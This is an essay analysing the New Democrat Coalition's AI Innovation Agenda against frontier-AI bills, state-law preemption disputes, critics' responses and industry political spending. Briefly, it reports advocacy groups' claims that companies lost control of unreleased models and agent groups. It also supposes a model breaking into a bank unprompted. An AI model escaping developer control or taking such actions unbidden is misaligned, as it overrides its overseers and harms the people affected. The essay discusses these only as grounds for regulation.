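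Licensing also worries people because it may protect the companies that already have licenses. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI once openly called for licensing powerful models, but policymakers have since moved toward having developers publish safety frameworks. The New Dems were therefore in the mainstream when they rejected licensing in 2025. Daniel Castro makes a broader economic case in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (November 2026). He fears that pauses and sweeping rules would hold back American companies, and would rather have Congress speed up the use of AI in health care, education and manufacturing. He does, however, support CAISI and more money for safety research.

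The case for regulating development is that some harms come too early, or are too large, for a penalty on misuse to help. For example, a company can lose control of a model before releasing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, made this argument to Senate leaders in September. They pointed to that summer's incidents with groups of AI agents and said companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for binding government standards and for independent evaluations both before companies use a model internally and before they sell it.

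Deterrence also depends on being able to find and punish the attacker. A criminal who uses a model to attack a water system may be overseas or impossible to identify, and no fine would undo the attack. The developer is easy to find and can still change the model. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, made a similar argument in the Senate. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) compared the situation to social media, which Congress had left to regulate itself, and favored independent monitors inside AI companies.

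The New Dems' argument is convincing for scams and fake videos but not for frontier models, as they partly concede by making an exception for AGI. Their objection to licensing also doesn't fully justify voluntary testing, because Congress could require audits without requiring licenses. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who shares the New Dems' dislike of "micromanaging model development," praised a bill with compulsory audits for that reason in *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

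### A company about to release a model

Suppose one of the largest American developers has finished a model that can find and exploit flaws in banking software, and plans to release it next month.

If Congress had enacted the Innovation Agenda as written, the company could choose whether to offer the model to CAISI for testing. It might have to meet a transparency standard, if Congress made one compulsory, but it would not need a license or have to register the model. If a customer later used the model to rob a bank, the customer would face the penalty. The government could intervene earlier only under the exception for threatening models, and someone would first have to decide how to apply that exception.

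Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would treat the company very differently.

The FRONTIER Act is the mildest. Obernolte introduced it with Trahan and four other members on July 23 as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In that version, the company would publish a safety framework and file a transparency report before release, undergo independent audits, and report serious safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security.

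Trahan then toughened the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) explains that independent evaluators would get embedded access to the largest laboratories, and developers would have to report near misses. The government could order a specific fix, or pause a model if the developer had failed to deal adequately with a catastrophic risk. The company in the example could release on schedule unless the government found such a failure. As Hashim and colleagues note, the bill contains no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have to argue about what counts as adequate.

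Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would bar the company from releasing the model until the government approved it. Independent organizations would do the testing. This amounts to licensing, which the New Dems' clause rules out unless the model falls under the exception.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Government evaluators would work inside a company and test its model before the company used it, even internally. The model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release. If the model later broke into a bank without being told to, the company would be liable to the bank. The agenda does not cover such cases, where nobody has misused the model.

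The draft would also let CAISI intervene earlier in development. CAISI could require a company to keep within limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to build them, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would be a clear example of "strictly regulating model development".

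| | Innovation Agenda | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Voluntary | Independent evaluators | Independent evaluators | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Approval before release | No | No | Yes | No license, but the model must meet government standards |
| Power to stop a model | Unclear, under the AGI exception | Yes, if the developer handles a catastrophic risk badly | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes |
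| Stronger state laws | Not addressed | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The strictest draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the company could release this model, and probably several successors, before the main rules applied in July 2028.

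Of the three, the FRONTIER Act is closest to what the New Dems asked for, since it relies on disclosure and testing and requires no license. The main difference is that developers must take part. The SAFE AI Act is much further away, although its sponsors, Beyer and Jacobs, were both vice chairs of the AI Working Group, whose endorsed bills did not regulate frontier developers.

### "Uniform federal standards"

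The Innovation Agenda calls for "robust protection and enforcement for privacy and consumer safety through uniform federal standards", but it does not use the word "preemption". Its privacy section adds that federal laws should provide "uniformity in consumer protection and industry compliance".

A uniform federal standard can be a floor, which sets a minimum that states can add to, or a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more. A floor would give all consumers the same minimum protection, but it would not make compliance uniform for companies, which would still have to follow California's extra rules in California. The second phrase therefore leans toward a ceiling, and a lobbyist for preemption could reasonably quote it. But both phrases are about consumers and privacy, and neither clearly covers state laws on the safety of frontier models.

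The New Dems almost certainly knew about the dispute over state AI laws. The House had passed a Republican budget bill in 2025 that included a ten-year ban on such laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 at the start of July, about three weeks before the agenda came out. According to Trahan, the White House then tried and failed to attach the ban to a defense bill, and ordered the Justice Department to take action against states with their own AI laws.

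States meanwhile passed frontier AI laws, which Congress had not done. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits.

### The three-year freeze

Obernolte and Trahan tried to replace these laws with a national one. On June 4, 2026, they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It would have required developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and to hire licensed auditors to check on them twice a year. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have written CAISI into law with $100 million a year, but it would have ended the center's authority after three years, while the New Dems want the center to be permanent.

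In return, Congress would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still have regulated how people use AI. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", in the words of Trahan's office. State attorneys general could still have enforced the new national standards. A California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data would no longer have been enforceable.

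The sponsors argued in Bloomberg Government that the most advanced systems come from one state and affect all 50, so protection should not depend on where a person lives. That is a fair point about Americans in the other 47 states, which had no frontier law, but a federal floor would have protected them just as well. The freeze mainly helped developers by sparing them additional state rules, and Republicans may have required it in exchange for their support.

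Critics thought the draft's federal rules did not justify its preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the draft turned the states' floor into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that, as written, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

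The draft's preemption would have combined badly with the Innovation Agenda. The New Dems want the federal government to regulate AI development lightly, and the draft would have stopped states from regulating it. If Congress had followed both, frontier developers would have faced very few binding rules, federal or state, for three years. Obernolte and Trahan avoided this by pairing preemption with compulsory audits, which the New Dems had not asked for.

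The House Democratic AI Commission, which was working on a plan for the party, rejected the draft the same day. In the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), its leaders wrote that the text "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as the basis for productive talks. They did not mention state laws or name any provision they wanted changed. The leaders were Ted Lieu of California, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, and Valerie Foushee, who chairs the coalition's AI Task Force.

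The statement does not represent the coalition's view, although Foushee took part in it. Lieu told reporters that the commission "only speaks for itself" (Roll Call, *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, 2026). He said he shared Trahan's urgency but wanted a real consensus first, and he promised a framework by the end of the year.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the freeze when they turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July, and by December none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah to write its own safeguards.

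The New Democrat Coalition does not seem to have taken a position on preemption, on the June draft or on any of the three later proposals. Its May 2026 governing agenda listed no bills on frontier safety. The coalition's members took different positions. Trahan, who had belonged to the 2023 working group, helped write the freeze, Foushee helped reject the draft that contained it, and Beyer and Jacobs wrote a bill without one. Trahan could have cited the agenda's call for uniformity in defense of the freeze, but the coalition had apparently never asked Congress to override a state law.

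## How commentators received the agenda

Few people outside the coalition wrote about the Innovation Agenda, and nobody seems to have published a full analysis of it. Axios covered the launch with a news report and an interview. After that, the agenda got a sentence or two in articles about other things, usually the House Democratic AI Commission or the industry's political spending. The published criticism consists of two sentences, and the second relies on the first.

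The agenda also was not seen as the position of the Democratic Party as a whole, though it came from a large caucus. More than a year after the launch, Axios wrote in *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) that the party "hasn't yet articulated its vision" for AI.

### The launch

Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* (2025) called the agenda an alternative to the Republican approach, but noted that the New Dems shared the Republicans' and the White House's emphasis on innovation. Axios wrote that both parties "give lip service" to protecting workers, so people would be watching how each handled job training and technology exports. The New Dems had a fairly specific plan for training but almost none for exports.

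Two months later, Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* (2025) found other Democrats echoing the coalition's message about workers, though they proposed different methods. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted technology companies to pay into a trust fund to support union-led apprenticeships. Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley congressman, said workers should get a share of the profits from higher productivity. The New Dems would give employers tax credits for training, so taxpayers would bear much of the cost.

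### Liccardo's defense

In Axios' *Q&A with Silicon Valley Rep. Sam Liccardo* (2025), Liccardo sympathized with technology leaders who had told him that Democrats were the party of innovation under Presidents Clinton and Obama but had since lost their way. They complained of excessive regulation and of politicians who made laws about a technology without first learning how it worked.

Axios then asked about how quickly companies were releasing AI models, given the risk to jobs. Liccardo answered that policymakers should work faster instead of "pretending that we can slow down the rest of the world". He said people had waited about three decades for Congress to pass more privacy legislation, and that Congress had even less time to act on AI. He added that it might in some cases need to create an agency with the authority and flexibility to be "nimble".

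It is hard to both learn before regulating and regulate faster. An agency is a sensible way to try, because its staff can keep studying the technology and change the rules without a new act of Congress. But the New Dems did not propose one, and the CAISI they envisaged would have no power to regulate. The closest they came to Liccardo's idea in the agenda was a general wish for regulation that can "expedite decision making". His agency would at least have settled who applies the agenda's exception for threatening models.

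Liccardo returned to the idea in March 2026, when San José Spotlight reported that he was exploring a bill to create an appointed, bipartisan body that would set AI safety standards, and to exempt companies that met them from stricter state laws. The agenda did not mention any exemption from state law.

Liccardo told Axios that, before the launch, he had brought first-term members of both parties together to meet Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. They discussed incentives for companies to follow best practices and a federal standard that would preempt state law. Liccardo's 2026 proposal combined the two. The idea did not necessarily come from Altman, since other members of Congress were also seeking a deal that exchanged federal rules for preemption.

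### Two critical sentences

Henry Burke is a researcher at the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that studies corporate influence on government. In December 2025 he wrote in The American Prospect that the agenda "opposes broad regulation of the AI industry". He said the coalition would rather "regulate incrementally" and reach a "consensus for next steps" with AI companies.

Burke quoted the agenda accurately but added the reference to AI companies. In the agenda, Congress builds the consensus, and the sentence does not specify with whom. The New Dems support "voluntary collaboration with industry and developers" in the next paragraph, but in reference to safety work during development.

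Burke was right about "broad regulation" of AI model development, because the New Dems rejected licensing, registration and strict rules on development. But he left out the rules they did want, which included protections for children online, penalties for AI fraud, and a consumer privacy statute that would probably bind most companies that hold personal data, including AI developers. Still, the privacy statute might not have changed his mind, because the New Dems wanted federal law to provide "uniformity", and in the same article he criticized a 2022 bill that would have replaced state data protection laws with a weaker national standard.

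The other sentence comes from a letter of January 8, 2026 to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. The Revolving Door Project (2026) and eleven other groups wrote that the agenda "took an industry-friendly approach to AI regulation". Their only source for the claim was the article by Burke, who works for the Revolving Door Project. The letter is evidence that more organizations shared his view, but not that anyone else had checked it against the agenda's text.

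"Industry-friendly" is nonetheless a fair description. Liccardo said he wanted to win the industry back, and the New Dems would let companies test models voluntarily "without penalty". But they were friendlier to small companies than to large ones, at least in opposing rules that would entrench the biggest AI developers. The critics also overlooked the civil rights passage, which is easier to criticize because it has no means of enforcement.

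Burke's more serious objection was to courting Silicon Valley at all. He argued that Democrats could not offer the industry more than Trump did. Google, Meta and Microsoft had donated to the president's White House ballroom, and the industry was getting loan guarantees, federal land for data centers and protection from regulation. He thought courting these companies would also weaken the message on energy costs that had just won Democrats elections in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia.

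If Burke is right, the New Dems were wrong to expect Trump's tariffs and research cuts to drive technology companies back to the Democrats. Burke and Liccardo were partly talking about different companies, since Burke's examples are giants and Liccardo was most concerned about startups. But the investors who finance startups have also put a great deal of money into fighting state AI laws, so small companies may not be easier to win over.

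### The House Democratic AI Commission

Burke and the twelve groups were really writing about the Commission. Jeffries announced it on December 9, 2025. It was to meet throughout 2026 and develop expertise "in partnership with the innovation community" (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, 2025). He chose Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee as co-chairs. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone joined them because they were the senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, respectively. Foushee and Gottheimer are both New Dems; Gottheimer appears in a list of members' committee seats from the New Democrat Coalition (2025).

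The groups wanted Jeffries to appoint members with "pro-consumer, pro-worker" records. They objected to Gottheimer partly because he had said that House Democrats "are not against federal preemption bills, if they have appropriate carve-outs". The only evidence they gave against Rep. Valerie Foushee in the letter was that she had "reportedly helped write" the Innovation Agenda. The launch announcement on her website confirms her role, listing her as one of the three members who led the work.

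Foushee and Lieu responded in Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). Foushee said the Commission would make sure that "every American shares in the benefits of AI", and pointed to her record on civil rights and antitrust. Lieu said he wanted Congress to pass a federal standard, and that he was asking the industry whether it would rather have rules from 17 states. Neither defended the agenda. Foushee's point about civil rights was reasonable, since she had promoted the passages on equity, but her point about antitrust was odd, because the agenda she helped lead recommends that enforcers not focus on a company's size.

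### Industry money

Critics of the Commission also pointed to its members' finances. Shaw and Moore (2025) reported in *The Democrats’ New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* that Gottheimer held as much as tens of millions of dollars in technology stock and had sponsored a bill to let financial firms test AI products under looser rules. Burke added that Foushee had won a crowded primary in 2022 with the help of almost $1 million from a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who later went to prison. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections.

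The sums grew much larger before the 2026 election. AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). In *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, Goldstein (2026) reviewed campaign finance records and found that the Commission's five leaders had received outsized support from AI-linked donors and groups. He wrote that the spending "seems intended" to shape the party's AI policy, which is a judgment about the donors' intent rather than the spending's effect.

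Liccardo's connection to this money is an endorsement from Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants the federal government to take over AI regulation from the states. The PAC also endorsed other members of both parties. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In spring 2026 a coalition including Common Cause and the Tech Oversight Project asked Liccardo to reject the endorsement. He did not answer when San José Spotlight asked whether he would.

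Liccardo's spokesperson said the office did not expect any money from the group, and that Liccardo would accept preemption only if a federal framework first covered transparency, child safety and the risks of AI agents. Khanna, who had no such endorsement, defended Liccardo as "principled" and said he had "led on AI safety".

Campaign records showed no money from Leading the Future to Liccardo or to a separate committee that supports him. The lack of direct donations to Liccardo means little, because super PACs may not give to candidates directly and usually help by buying advertisements. The endorsement is also weak evidence of Liccardo's views, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the group had endorsed three more Democrats, all of whom had said that AI needs regulation.

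None of this shows that donations changed the Innovation Agenda. Leading the Future started in August 2025, a month after the agenda came out, and donors often choose politicians who already agree with them. Politicians can also write with future donors in mind, but nobody has produced evidence that the New Dems did. In Foushee's case, the text is, if anything, evidence against this, because the passages she promoted, on equity and recruitment, are among the few where the agenda states what technology companies "must" do.

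There is better evidence that the industry influenced the agenda by talking to Liccardo. He described its complaints at length, and the New Dems addressed several of them in the agenda, including the complaint about antitrust. A more suspicious reader might ask why the coalition dropped the watermark requirement in Liccardo's draft, which would have given AI companies a new duty. The New Dems have not explained the change.

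### Support for a similar approach

Some centrists outside Congress wanted much the same thing as the New Dems. Third Way, a center-left think tank, published its own AI plan, *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, on July 23, 2025, the day before the Innovation Agenda. The plan argued that Democrats had gone from being the party of technology to one of "skepticism and hostility", while Republicans were too attached to deregulation. Its author, Sexton, said in Semafor's *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump’s AI agenda* that many people thought congressional Democrats did not know what the party wanted on AI, and that the plan was meant to help them work with the industry.

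Liccardo had made almost the same diagnosis in his newspaper column that month. But Sexton was responding to Trump's plan and did not discuss the New Dems' agenda. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, who in November 2026 opposed sweeping AI rules and supported CAISI, did not discuss it either. Sexton's and Castro's positions show that the New Dems' approach had allies in Washington.

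Some Democrats thought that attacking the industry also carried political risks. A House Democratic staffer told Axios in January 2026 that if the party simply condemned data centers, as Senator Bernie Sanders had, it could look as "myopic and one-sided" as the Republicans. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, an AI safety lobbying group, advised Democrats to follow centrists such as Senator Mark Warner, Parikh's former boss. Warner had opened his reelection campaign by talking about AI, affordability and jobs while promising innovation.

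No AI safety group seems to have commented on the agenda. Parikh's advice seems to have come closest, but he did not mention it. No union appears to have responded either. The National Black Justice Collective, a civil rights group, signed the January letter, but about half of the signatories were environmental organizations, and the letter did not discuss the agenda's passage on racial disparities. These groups probably had little reason to study a minority caucus's outline with no bill attached. Several did respond when members of Congress wrote legislation in 2026.

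### A Democratic House

The coalition will have more power from January 2027. Democrats won back the House in November 2026 with at least 258 of 435 seats, their largest majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). The coalition admitted 40 incoming members and now has 142, more than half of the new Democratic caucus. The St. Louis American's *Budzinski elected chair of House Democratic coalition* (2026) reported that members chose Nikki Budzinski of Illinois, the vice chair for policy, to replace Brad Schneider as chair.

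Democrats can lose 40 of their own votes and still pass a bill if every member votes and all Republicans oppose it. The New Dems could therefore block any party-line AI bill if they voted together, but so could any other 41 Democrats, including progressives who wanted stricter rules. The New Dems are also 76 votes short of a majority on their own, and they have not been united on AI. They split over preemption in 2026.

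The members who led the Commission are gaining power too. House Democrats elected Lieu unopposed as their caucus chair, the fourth-highest post in their leadership, according to Political Wire's *Ted Lieu Is Elected House Democratic Caucus Chair* (2026). Lofgren and Pallone would normally become chairs of their committees, which handle much of the House's AI legislation. The January letter objected to Lieu and Lofgren by name.

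Until now the New Dems could blame a Republican House for the fate of their AI bills. In 2027 their own party will decide which bills get House hearings and votes, but those bills will still have to pass the Senate and get either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. AI may not be among the coalition's first priorities. In the New Democrat Coalition's *New Dems Welcome 40 New Members, Coalition Grows to Record 142 Members* (2026), Schneider said voters had given the New Dems a mandate to lower costs and "root out corruption", but did not mention AI.
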